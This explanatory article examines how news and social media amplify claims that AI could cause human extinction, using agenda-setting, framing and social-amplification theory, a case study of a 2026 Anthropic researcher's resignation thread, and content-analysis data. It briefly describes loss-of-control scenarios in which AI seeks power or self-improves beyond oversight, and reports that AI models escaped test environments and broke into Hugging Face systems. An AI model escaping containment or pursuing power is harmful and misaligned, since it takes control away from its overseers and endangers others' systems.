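# Media amplification of AI catastrophe claims and its effect on public understanding of AI risk

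## What are AI catastrophe claims, and how can media enlarge a risk?

An AI catastrophe claim is a public statement that artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a disaster of comparable scale. For years such claims circulated mainly among philosophers, computer scientists and the readers of a few blogs, but since 2023 newspapers, broadcasters, podcasts and social media have carried them to very large audiences. Many of the people who make these claims work or have worked at companies that build advanced AI, which makes their claims insider warnings. Researchers can study how the coverage affects its audience without knowing whether the claims are true or how likely a catastrophe is.

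An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the concept, defined it in *Existential Risks* (2002) as the risk of an outcome that would wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A world war from which humanity could recover does not qualify. Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute (2015) conceded that the phrase is jargon and suggested that "extinction risk" would sometimes serve better, because everyone understands it. But that term may lead an audience to picture everyone dying and overlook a future in which people survive but permanently lose control over their future.

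Immediate harms are damage that AI already does or is about to do, such as discrimination, disinformation and job loss. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 academic papers on AI and existential risk, found many bold claims with thin support, and argued that such speculation hinders the regulation of present harms. The distraction hypothesis is that attention to existential risk draws concern away from immediate harms. Experiments can test this because it is a claim about how people's attention works.

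Coverage of AI risk often uses the term p(doom), which means a person's own estimate of the probability that AI leads to catastrophe. This estimate is a judgement, and there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check it against.

### What could go wrong

In the misuse scenario, people use AI to do the damage. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, included AI-made bioweapons in a list of dangers he emailed to a CBS reporter (Bova, 2023, *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*).

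Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not choose, and they cannot stop it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's chatbots, described a version of this in the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*. He imagined a bad actor such as Vladimir Putin giving robots the ability to set their own sub-goals, one of which might be to get more power. Power is useful for almost any goal, so a machine could seek it without any intent to harm people. Hinton called this a "nightmare scenario". It begins as misuse and ends as loss of control, and these categories overlap in most real warnings.

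A self-improving AI would do the research to build a more capable successor, which would do the same research faster, and human oversight might fall behind. Hinton raised this possibility on CBS in March 2023, saying, "We have to think hard about how you control that" (Prakash, 2023, *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google*). Although self-improvement would not itself kill anyone, it matters in these arguments because it could bring on a loss of control quickly, with little time to correct mistakes.

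### How the claims reached the public

In 2014 the entrepreneur Elon Musk called AI "our biggest existential threat", a remark that Bareis and colleagues cite as an early landmark. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* the same year. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the book took the worry from a circle of online writers to the *New York Times* best-seller list and partly motivated the founding of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

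Three episodes in the spring of 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, gave AI catastrophe claims a far larger audience. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It asked in one paragraph whether machines should flood the public with propaganda and automate away all the jobs, and whether anyone should build "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". Elon Musk signed it, as did Yoshua Bengio, a founder of modern AI research. The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May and later more than 31,000.

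Hinton had not signed. On 1 May the *New York Times* published an interview in which he said that he had left Google and partly regretted his life's work. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) reported his explanation on Twitter that he had left "so that I could talk about the dangers of AI" without considering the effect on the company. He also made less alarming points in interviews that week. He told the BBC that at 75 it was time to retire, that Google had been "very responsible", that AI would bring more benefits than risks in the shorter term, and that he did not think development should stop.

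On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) reported that a preamble, more than twice as long, explained that experts found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might "open up discussion". The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign. Unlike the pause letter, the statement made no demands of companies and did not mention jobs or propaganda, so people who disagreed about nearly everything else could sign it. It was also short enough for a news report to quote in full.

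### Agenda setting and framing

One of the oldest findings in research on how news shapes opinion is agenda setting, the media's influence on which issues people think about, as distinct from what they think of them. For *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 presidential campaign, all of whom had not firmly decided how to vote. They asked which issues concerned the voters most, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political content of the nine newspapers, magazines and television programmes that supplied nearly all of the town's campaign news. The emphasis that major stories gave to the main issues correlated with the voters' emphasis at +0.967, where +1 is a perfect correlation.

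That correlation is less reliable than it looks, because the tables list only five issues by name and a correlation across so few points can easily be high. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the match does not prove influence, since they compared a whole town with all of its news and did not follow individuals. Editors might also have been following what voters already cared about. Another result does support media influence. In 18 of 24 comparisons, voters' priorities matched the news as a whole more closely than the news about their favoured candidate. If they had paid attention only to news about that candidate, their priorities should have matched that news best.

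Agenda setting raises an issue's salience, meaning how readily it comes to mind and how much it counts when people rank their priorities. Framing stresses a particular aspect of the issue, which suggests what the problem is and what to do about it. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, lists four things a frame can do: define a problem, name its cause, pass moral judgement and propose a remedy. The pause letter did all four. Its signatories blamed an "out-of-control race" between laboratories, objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders", and asked for a moratorium. The one-sentence statement presents a problem and barely hints at a remedy, but blames no one. Entman stresses that such omissions can guide an audience as much as anything in the text.

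His main illustration is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When the safe option was described as saving 200 people, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same expected result. When the same option was described as 400 people dying, 22 percent chose it. News stories rarely differ only in wording. A story about AI in medicine and a story about AI and extinction contain different facts, so a change of opinion after reading one of them may come from new information as well as from emphasis.

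The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman, in *Framing Theory* (2007), used a simple model that separates these two routes. An attitude is the sum of each consideration's value times its weight:

Attitude = v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …

Here v is how good or bad something looks in one respect, and w is how much that respect counts at the moment of judging. The weights add up to 1. Suppose someone judges AI by its promise for medicine (+4) and the danger of extinction (−6). If medicine has a weight of 0.7 and extinction 0.3, the person's attitude is 2.8 − 1.8 = +1.0, which is mildly in favour. If a week of extinction headlines shifts both weights to 0.5, the attitude becomes 2.0 − 3.0 = −1.0, which is mildly against.

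The person has switched sides, even though they think medicine is as promising and extinction as bad as they did before. The two terms cancel out when extinction has a weight of 0.4, so the shift in attention need not be large. A persuasive article could produce a similar reversal by making extinction seem worse. With the original weights, lowering the value of extinction from −6 to −10 gives 2.8 − 3.0 = −0.2. A pollster who asks only whether people support AI development cannot tell whether a person's attention shifted or their beliefs changed.

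The model describes what happens if a frame takes hold, and many frames do not. Entman warns that a frame can be prominent in a text without influencing readers, because it does not fit the ideas they already have. Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research three decades later and concluded that framing is powerful but its effects are "not inevitable", since people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

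### The social amplification of risk

Agenda setting and framing describe how a message affects its audience. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) follows a risk through a whole society and tries to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause public uproar and large economic losses. In its model, an event produces a signal, "stations" pass the signal on, and the public responds, which causes ripple effects.

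The event is something that happens at a particular time and place, such as an accident, a leak or a report of exposure. No AI extinction event has occurred, so the events here are mostly statements, test results and departures.

An event's signal is what people think it reveals about the hazard. A train wreck that kills many may cause little wider alarm, because people think they understand trains, but a small accident at a nuclear reactor can lead people to think that nobody has the technology under control and that worse will follow. Kasperson and colleagues list resignations "in conscience" among the events with potentially high signal value, and say people may infer from them that managers are concealing the risks and cannot be trusted. Hinton tried to prevent that inference by praising Google, and told the BBC that his praise was "more credible if I don't work for Google". Others leave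 in open protest, as a researcher at Anthropic did in September 2026.

Stations are the people and institutions that receive the signal and send it on. They include scientists, the agencies that manage the risk, news media, activist groups, opinion leaders, and circles of friends and colleagues. Each station drops most of what comes in, strengthens or weakens some of the rest, and may attach new images. The 2023 statement passed through several stations. Its signatories asked that work on extinction risk be given the same priority as work on pandemics and nuclear war, but the heading of the Center for AI Safety's own press release compared the dangers themselves: "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War". Bova, writing for *Entrepreneur* a day later, quoted the sentence in full and added "Yikes." The BBC's report on Hinton's interview also added a metaphor, closing with a "speeding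 train" that might one day "start building its own tracks".

Kasperson and colleagues name four features of the information flow that may make a risk seem larger: its volume, dispute among experts, dramatic presentation, and the symbols that come with it. A large volume of information can have this effect whether or not it is accurate. Even if half the experts in a debate are reassuring, people may still think that nobody understands the hazard. Word of mouth can also distort a risk. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe an experiment by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message on a controversial topic down a chain, and their changes to it amplified the risk.

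People first interpret the risk. They rely on mental shortcuts, compare their impressions with those of their peers, attach values to what they have heard, decide whether to tolerate or oppose the risk, and perhaps act. Once views on the issue become a sign of belonging to a political or social group, people hold them more firmly and new evidence changes their minds less. Some places and technologies acquire a stigma, and people avoid them.

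Ripple effects are consequences that spread beyond the people first affected. The release of radioactivity at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 was unlikely to kill anyone, yet it led to stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors worldwide and greater opposition to nuclear power. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin cheese, worldwide consumption fell by more than a quarter, and French producers who had at first welcomed their rivals' trouble also lost sales. For AI, the ripple effects so far are largely political. Bareis and colleagues cite a September 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, repeated the Center for AI Safety's warning. They also cite SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for harm, but was vetoed by the governor.

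The same process can also make a risk seem smaller, which Kasperson and colleagues call attenuation. Their examples are radon gas in homes, smoking, and driving without a seat belt, all well-documented dangers that drew little public interest at the time. Amplification therefore doesn't mean exaggeration. They also reject the distinction between a "true" risk and a socially distorted one, because public reactions have real consequences and can raise or lower the danger itself. The definition in *The social amplification of risk and low-level radiation* (Kasperson, 2012) still includes both amplification and attenuation.

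The framework's inventors offered it as a "fledgling" scheme that still needed testing. An early test, *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, compared physical damage, media coverage, public perceptions and economic effects across 128 hazard events. It concluded that social processes substantially shape the impacts, and that amplification varies systematically with the kind of risk. The framework is harder to apply to extinction from AI than to these events. With radon or a reactor leak, an analyst can compare public concern with a technical estimate and see whether the public is too worried or not worried enough. Experts on AI disagree about whether the danger exists at all, so there is no agreed estimate to compare with public concern. The framework can still help analysts trace how a warning spreads and changes, but they cannot use it to judge whether the resulting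 level of concern is too high or too low.

### Belief, worry, priority and action

"Public concern" covers at least four things that researchers measure separately: believing that a risk is real, worrying about it, ranking it high among other problems, and doing something about it. None of these guarantees the next. For example, most people believe they will die but do not spend the day worrying about it.

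Agenda setting most directly affects how people rank issues. A change of frame can alter people's support for a technology without changing their beliefs, as in the invented example. In the chain that Kasperson and colleagues describe, action comes last, after interpretation and intention, and the process can stop at any point before people act.

Polls and events around AI show how widely these outcomes can differ. The Center for AI Safety, which had an interest in the result, cited a 2023 poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI threatens humanity's future. Two years later, a survey by the group Seismic found that existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group, Transformer reported. The questions differed, and it is easier to agree that AI threatens humanity than to rank that threat above job loss or surveillance. In March 2026, between a few dozen and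 a couple of hundred people attended a march that activists had called in San Francisco to stop the AI race.

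## How did one researcher's resignation put AI extinction on the evening news?

On 8 September 2026, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and explained why in seven posts on X. CNN interviewed him the next day, and CBS, Fox and ABC followed within the week. He had been at Anthropic for four months, he leaked no documents, and better-known people had already made most of his points. The content of his warning therefore cannot by itself explain why it reached so many more people than earlier ones.

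### The first week

Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage when a language model learns from a very large body of text, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon's Media Tour Has Begun* reports that he gave the *Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before he posted his thread. The newspaper published it 18 minutes before the thread went up, according to the blogger paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026).

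In his first post, Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that surpasses human abilities. Many headlines borrowed a line from further down the thread, where he wrote that the people who build AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the ...". He said Anthropic's staff understood the stakes but carried on because they thought nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. He suggested that the way out might include a temporary ban on making models more capable.

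Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon the same evening. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and he put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Hubinger replied about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, based on the posting times encoded in the post IDs linked in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (Lambert, 2026).

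The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) pointed out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast. He soon added in another post that Anthropic's own risk report gives present AI little chance of gaining such power. Two more of the company's safety researchers backed Coxon. Samuel Marks wrote that extinction "could happen in the next few years" and that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones, as Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reported. Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

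Anderson Cooper interviewed Coxon on CNN on Wednesday 9 September. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), a seven-minute segment broadcast the same day, the presenter questioned a *Wall Street Journal* reporter about the case. The Associated Press and CNN also distributed wire stories, which other news organisations republish, and someone created a Wikipedia article about Coxon. On Thursday he appeared in The Megyn Kelly Show's *Anthropic Whistleblower Breaks Down the Path* (2026), billed as his first long-form interview. Bret Baier interviewed him on Fox, a Fox panel discussed whether AI could become a "super weapon", and a local station, Fox 10 Phoenix, ran *AI extinction warning issued by former Anthropic researcher*.

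The story also reached people who do not follow technology news. The singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take Coxon seriously. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Emily Forlini (2026) wrote that an AI warning had come up for the first time in her group chat with reporters who do not cover technology. One of them, an arts reporter, asked her what to do about "the impending AI apocalypse".

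Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded on Saturday 12 September with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he called on AI companies to develop the technology more slowly and wrote, "I believe we owe it to humanity to try." Coxon told ABC's Sunday programme *This Week* that the essay was "great" and a substantial step towards what he wanted (ABC News, *Former Anthropic, OpenAI employee sounds alarm over AI development pace*, 2026). The same day, paddo reported, Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy, as Coxon had floated a ban on capability improvements, while Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

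### What 169 million views means

The view count on Coxon's first post became part of the story, and it rose so fast that reports hours apart gave different figures. Amanda Harding reported 86 million views on Wednesday morning in *Anthropic Researcher Claims AI Could 'Kill Us All,' Publicly Quits*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million later that day, and Forlini reported over 150 million on Thursday. By Sunday 13 September, paddo counted 169 million. A copy of the post in a newsletter two days later, Sam Osterhout's *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (2026), still showed 169 million. So roughly half of the views came in the first night, and the post had almost stopped spreading by the fifth day.

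These figures count views rather than people. According to X's *About view counts*, any logged-in user who sees a post adds a view, wherever on X they see it. Someone who sees it on a computer and again on a phone adds two, and authors' views of their own posts also count. X's explanation mentions no minimum time on screen, so a person who scrolls past may count as much as one who reads every word. Yet Kaitlyn Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press story *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, wrote that the posts had "reached more than 100 million people overnight". The number of people who saw them on X must be lower, and nobody outside the company can tell by how much. But the count also excludes views of posts embedded on other websites and everyone who saw the story on television or in a newspaper.

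The count of 169 million views is a good measure of how widely the resignation travelled, but not of how many people took in the catastrophe claim. It belongs to the first post in the thread, which does not mention extinction. That post contains the charge that two companies are "gambling with our lives", followed by "More thoughts below." A reader had to open the thread, or see a news report or somebody's reply, to learn that people inside the companies feared the death of everyone. The first post drew about 790,000 likes, roughly one for every 210 views.

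### From the thread to the headlines

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what other people believe. Colleagues could confirm or deny that they held the belief, and several confirmed it. Many news organisations reported the sentence as Coxon's own forecast. The headline on Forlini's article in *Fortune* was that a former Anthropic researcher "claims AI could kill us all by 2030". TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) likewise reported that Coxon himself believed AI could do this without regulation. Coxon clearly shares the fear, so the change is not false, but it replaces a claim that Hubinger's reply could support with one that it could not. Hubinger's agreement is good evidence that people at Anthropic hold the belief, but very little evidence that the belief is correct.

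Coxon wrote of "the people building AI" without qualifying how many of them hold this view. Lambert, who thinks the chance of complete extinction is too low to be worth discussing, wrote that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he was not sure they were a majority.

Other changes made the warning milder. Huamani's Associated Press story said Coxon had warned that "some" people in AI development believed it "could threaten human life". The CNN wire story by Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, *'Gambling with our lives'*, gave Hubinger's estimate as "under 10%" when he had written the opposite, and local stations republished the error. Harriet Williamson's (2026) headline, *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All Within a Decade'*, moved the deadline back by several years, apparently by confusing Coxon's "end of the decade" with Hubinger's "next decade".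 Within two days, some newsrooms had strengthened and others had weakened the same few sentences, as amplification stations do in Kasperson and colleagues' model.

The choice of headline mattered at least as much as the accuracy of the paraphrase. CBS used the words "could kill us all" in the title of one broadcast, while ABC's headline was about the pace of development and The Next Web's was about companies gambling with lives. An audience that sees only the CBS title learns that there is a danger. The other two headlines also point to a cause and to somebody who could act differently. PBS blamed the companies too, but its title had them "ignoring" catastrophic risks, while Coxon's complaint was nearly the reverse, that they understand the risks and go ahead anyway. The Next Web explained that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the competitive pressure on it, not fake.

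Reassuring details tended to appear lower down in the coverage. Coxon told Cooper that current AI is no threat to civilisation but that the speed of its improvement frightens him. Axios ran a headline about AI killing all humans, but told readers below it that nobody was warning of an imminent high-level threat and that the warnings were "impossible to validate or appraise". Some of the most dramatic phrases in the coverage, though, were Coxon's own. He told CBS that a very advanced intelligence "will be smart enough to kill us", and CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026) quoted him comparing AI development to *The Terminator*.

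News reports also made his credentials look stronger than they were. ABC introduced him as a former safety researcher, although he had moved from pretraining to safety research only a week before he quit, according to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026). The Indian broadcaster NDTV said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but that total covered his time at both companies. A commentator at The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet, complained that national coverage left out how briefly he had worked at Anthropic.

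Several outlets called Coxon a whistleblower, which usually means someone who exposes hidden wrongdoing, but he had exposed none. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors and that he worried about what the race would do in future. Ian Krietzberg, a Puck News reporter quoted by Forlini, said the thread was about broad ideas, not specific misconduct. Kasperson and colleagues associate resignations on principle with the inference that managers are hiding something. The whistleblower label encourages that inference, but Coxon's own account gives it little support.

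### Earlier insiders with smaller audiences

Jan Leike resigned as a leader of safety research at OpenAI in May 2024 and wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Nick Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Leike's post drew 6.1 million views. Coxon's total is about 28 times as large. Lichtenberg calls the two posts nearly identical, but it could matter that Leike's quoted line is a common complaint about a company's priorities, while Coxon wrote about everybody dying.

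Mrinank Sharma's resignation is a closer match. He left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, seven months before Coxon, and warned on the same platform that "the world is in peril". His post reached roughly one million views in 48 hours, while Coxon's passed 110 million in less time. Sharma left in part to write poetry. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) grouped his departure with others that week, including that of an OpenAI researcher who cited ethical concerns.

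Two warnings came much closer to Coxon's resignation. In July 2026 nearly 1,400 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Two days before Coxon resigned, Pachocki wrote that AI was advancing faster than researchers' ability to monitor and control it. Both warnings came from people far senior to Coxon, but neither drew nearly as much attention. Hinton's departure from Google in 2023 did make headlines around the world, but the story began with a newspaper interview, so there is no view count to compare with Coxon's.

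### Why this one spread

Coxon explained the coverage to *Wired* as "basically a question of timing". He pointed to a series of incidents that summer in which AI systems had escaped from isolated test environments. In the best known, OpenAI's models reached the internet during a security test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed a similar escape, and the two announcements came about a week apart. Lambert also points to the year's breakthroughs, such as an OpenAI result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. He compares public indifference to damp ground that had kept years of struck matches from starting a fire but had dried out by September.

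Lichtenberg's version of the argument has less to do with AI's abilities. Public opinion trackers found that Americans turned against data centres in February and March 2026, partly over electricity bills. By September, 64 percent of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said that building them rapidly was not a good thing. Someone who already resents an industry may be quicker to share a post accusing it of recklessness, whatever they think about extinction.

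Timing could explain why Coxon drew more attention than Sharma, who posted before the escapes and just as opinion on data centres was turning. It explains less well why most people never heard of the July letter or Pachocki's warning, since both came after the first escape and met the same irritated public. Public readiness may have been necessary for Coxon's success, but it was not enough.

Several writers credit Hubinger's reply for the attention the resignation received. Gold and colleagues wrote that the thread gained attention after he commented, and Axios wrote that his backing made the warning "vastly more explosive". paddo argues that companies met earlier resignations with silence, whereas this time "the building answered, and it agreed". A serving head of alignment research who volunteers a figure above 10 percent is harder to dismiss than a departing employee, who may have a grudge.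 The figure also gives editors a number for the headline.

The timing fits this explanation, since Hubinger replied within an hour and a half and nearly all the views came afterwards. But no published count shows how fast the thread was growing before he replied, and he may have replied partly because it was already spreading. The July letter again fits less well, because its signatories were current employees, some more senior than Hubinger, and their endorsement did not set off a comparable response.

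The letter lacked plain language about death and a person at the centre. Lambert writes that "fear sells" because it is the simplest story and people cannot look away from it. Coxon was 27 and had given up a job, and both he and Hubinger used the word "kill". A request for tools to pace development takes a reader much more effort to understand. Yet fear cannot be the whole explanation either, because Sharma's announcement that the world was in peril was also frightening but reached few people. The three explanations work better together: recent events had made the public receptive, the claim was blunt, and a colleague confirmed it almost at once. With only a handful of cases to compare, nobody can say how much each contributed.

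Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public for the first time gave business reporters and investors a reason to follow the story, but there is no evidence that it drove the views. Axios reported that the sale could value the company at $2 trillion, and some observers read Hubinger's post as fear marketing. Coxon had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. Leike's departure in 2024 also came amid corporate drama, six months after OpenAI's board had briefly removed its chief executive, and Lichtenberg thinks this made it look like an internal company matter.

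Supporters helped the thread spread. According to paddo, three accounts that post about AI policy shared it within 15 minutes. Lambert suspects, without direct evidence, that Coxon had told safety advocates of his plans and asked them to amplify the post, which Lambert calls normal practice. In *AI Safety, Explained*, Émile P. Torres (2026), a critic of the movement, describes an apparently "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. Coxon told CNN that he wanted his resignation to be of some use by spreading on social media, but told ABC that he had not hoped for any big response. Both statements can be true if he wanted attention and got far more than he expected. Advance notice to a newspaper and to friends can explain a fast start but not, by itself, 169 million views, which Lambert thinks nobody involved foresaw.

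Luck probably played a part as well. Lichtenberg describes what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more people repeat it. In a related process, an information cascade, people follow the many others who have endorsed something instead of relying on their own judgement. Small accidents, such as which large account shares a post first, can start either one. Because cascades can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, the size of Coxon's audience is no reason to think him more reliable than Sharma or Hinton.

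### The reaction in politics

Within about 48 hours Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, had called the risk "scary as hell". Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, proposed a ban on superintelligence and invited senators to a briefing the following week on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Sanders had been working on legislation to pause AI before Coxon posted, so the thread mainly gave him an audience. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, used the moment to promote the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill to set up oversight of advanced models. In Britain a former Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence.

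Others in Washington were unmoved or drew a different lesson. Emil Michael, the chief technology officer of the US Defense Department, said it was easy to get caught up in "this sort of doom loop" and described the thread as every existing fear gathered in one well-written tweet, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*. His department was in a legal dispute with Anthropic at the time over military use of its models. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, treated a warning about the whole industry as an allegation against one company, demanding that Anthropic's share sale wait until someone had investigated the whistleblower's claims.

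More researchers soon quit and gave similar warnings. By 17 September the Free Press Journal was linking to a story about two who had left Google DeepMind and said that AI "has the potential to kill us all".

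## How much news coverage of AI is about catastrophe?

Few news articles about AI mentioned existential risk in the years that researchers have measured. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, examined English-language news from January 2022 to October 2024. About 7 percent of the articles that reported some harm from AI mentioned an existential risk, or about 3 percent of all the AI articles in the study. Jobs, deception, privacy and discrimination came up far more often. But the count ends almost two years before the week of Coxon's resignation, when extinction could seem to dominate AI coverage, and it weights every article equally, however many people read it.

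### How researchers count

The figures come from content analysis, a method for turning a large body of text into numbers. Researchers choose a sample, usually by searching a news database for certain keywords over a fixed period. They write a coding scheme, a list of categories with rules for what belongs in each. For example, they have to decide whether an article about AI in nuclear command counts as coverage of existential risk. Coders then read the texts and apply the scheme.

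To check that the rules are clear, two or more coders work separately on some of the same texts. The percentage of cases on which they agree can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders each mark 5 articles out of 100 as being about extinction, but choose entirely different articles. They agree on 90 of the 100, because neither marked those, yet they do not agree on a single extinction story. Many researchers therefore use Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

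α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The two coders in the example disagree on 10 percent of articles and would disagree on about 9.5 percent by chance, so their alpha is about −0.05.

Tens of thousands of articles are too many for people to classify by hand, so researchers often use software and test it on a smaller set that people have classified. Recall is the share of true cases that the software finds, and precision is the share of the cases it flags that are correct.

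Automated coding can produce large errors. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) analysed the same coverage by hand and by machine. Politicians were 3.2 percent of the speakers in the hand count and 32.8 percent in the machine count. The software counted anyone who appeared as the subject of a sentence, while the human coders counted only people who put forward a view of AI.

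Even a perfect count cannot show whether the articles are accurate or how readers interpret them. It also cannot show whether 3 percent is too much or too little, because that depends partly on how likely a catastrophe is.

### A small share of articles

Allaham and colleagues studied news from 27 countries. They searched a global news database for 41 AI-related terms, kept only national news sites, and could download 42,853 articles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked out 16,312 that reported at least one negative impact of AI and summarised each impact in a sentence. Two of the researchers coded 1,060 of these summaries by hand, with close agreement (alpha = 0.97), and GPT-4o coded the rest.

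| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job loss, deception, interference in elections | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance on AI, loss of human creativity | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, hate speech, violent content | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
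| Environmental | Energy and water use, carbon emissions | 1.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100 percent because one article can report several kinds of risk. Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, but the researchers had started with twelve and dropped the six that GPT-4o recognised poorly. The ranking therefore leaves out some subjects, such as failures of AI governance, that might have ranked above existential risk.

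The 7.2 percent figure probably overstates how much of this coverage was about catastrophe. An article was included if even one of its impacts was existential, so a passing mention counted as much as a whole story about extinction. GPT-4o also applied the label too often. In the test set, it labelled about 48 summaries as existential, while the human coders had labelled 38. It found 95 percent of those 38, but about a quarter of the summaries it labelled existential belonged in other categories. The test set was small, but if the error was similar in the full sample, the true share would be nearer 6 percent.

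The figure may also be too high or too low because the researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted. The rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls, and they may mention extinction more or less often. Because the figure is an average over 34 months, a short peak, such as a burst of extinction stories in May 2023, would barely show.

Before ChatGPT, the most prestigious American newspapers rarely wrote about AI catastrophe. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) studied 208 articles published in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article for 40 features, with intercoder alphas generally above 0.80. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned massive job losses.

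The coverage was cautious, but mostly about AI failing to work as promised. More than half of the articles discussed its shortcomings, and complaints that it had fallen short of expectations were more common than grand promises. Benefits still outweighed costs in 46 percent of articles, while the reverse was true in 37 percent. Although the paper appeared in 2026, its sample ends five months before ChatGPT's release and almost nine months before the pause letter. It therefore provides a baseline but no evidence of how these newspapers handled the warnings of 2023.

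Research on later coverage suggests that existential risk became a regular theme but not the main one. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024*, a thematic analysis of established American media, lists it as one of five fears in that year's reporting, alongside disinformation, job displacement, algorithmic bias and environmental harm. Lee and Park, in *Framing Generative AI*, found that the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* most often discussed the societal and economic impacts of generative AI, which produces text and images.

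### Countries and political leanings

In the 27-country sample, existential risk appeared in 9.0 percent of the harm-reporting articles from Europe and the Middle East, compared with 6.7 percent in North America, and was least common in Africa. The researchers collected only articles in English, so Britain and Ireland supplied 87 percent of the "European" articles and Israel 92 percent of the "Middle Eastern" ones. The sample contains nothing from Latin America. The comparison therefore shows little about what people read in German, Arabic or Spanish.

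Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. The researchers took the political labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources. In Australia and New Zealand, the share in right-leaning outlets was 23.1 percent, but these outlets made up very little of the sample there, so a handful of articles could have produced that result.

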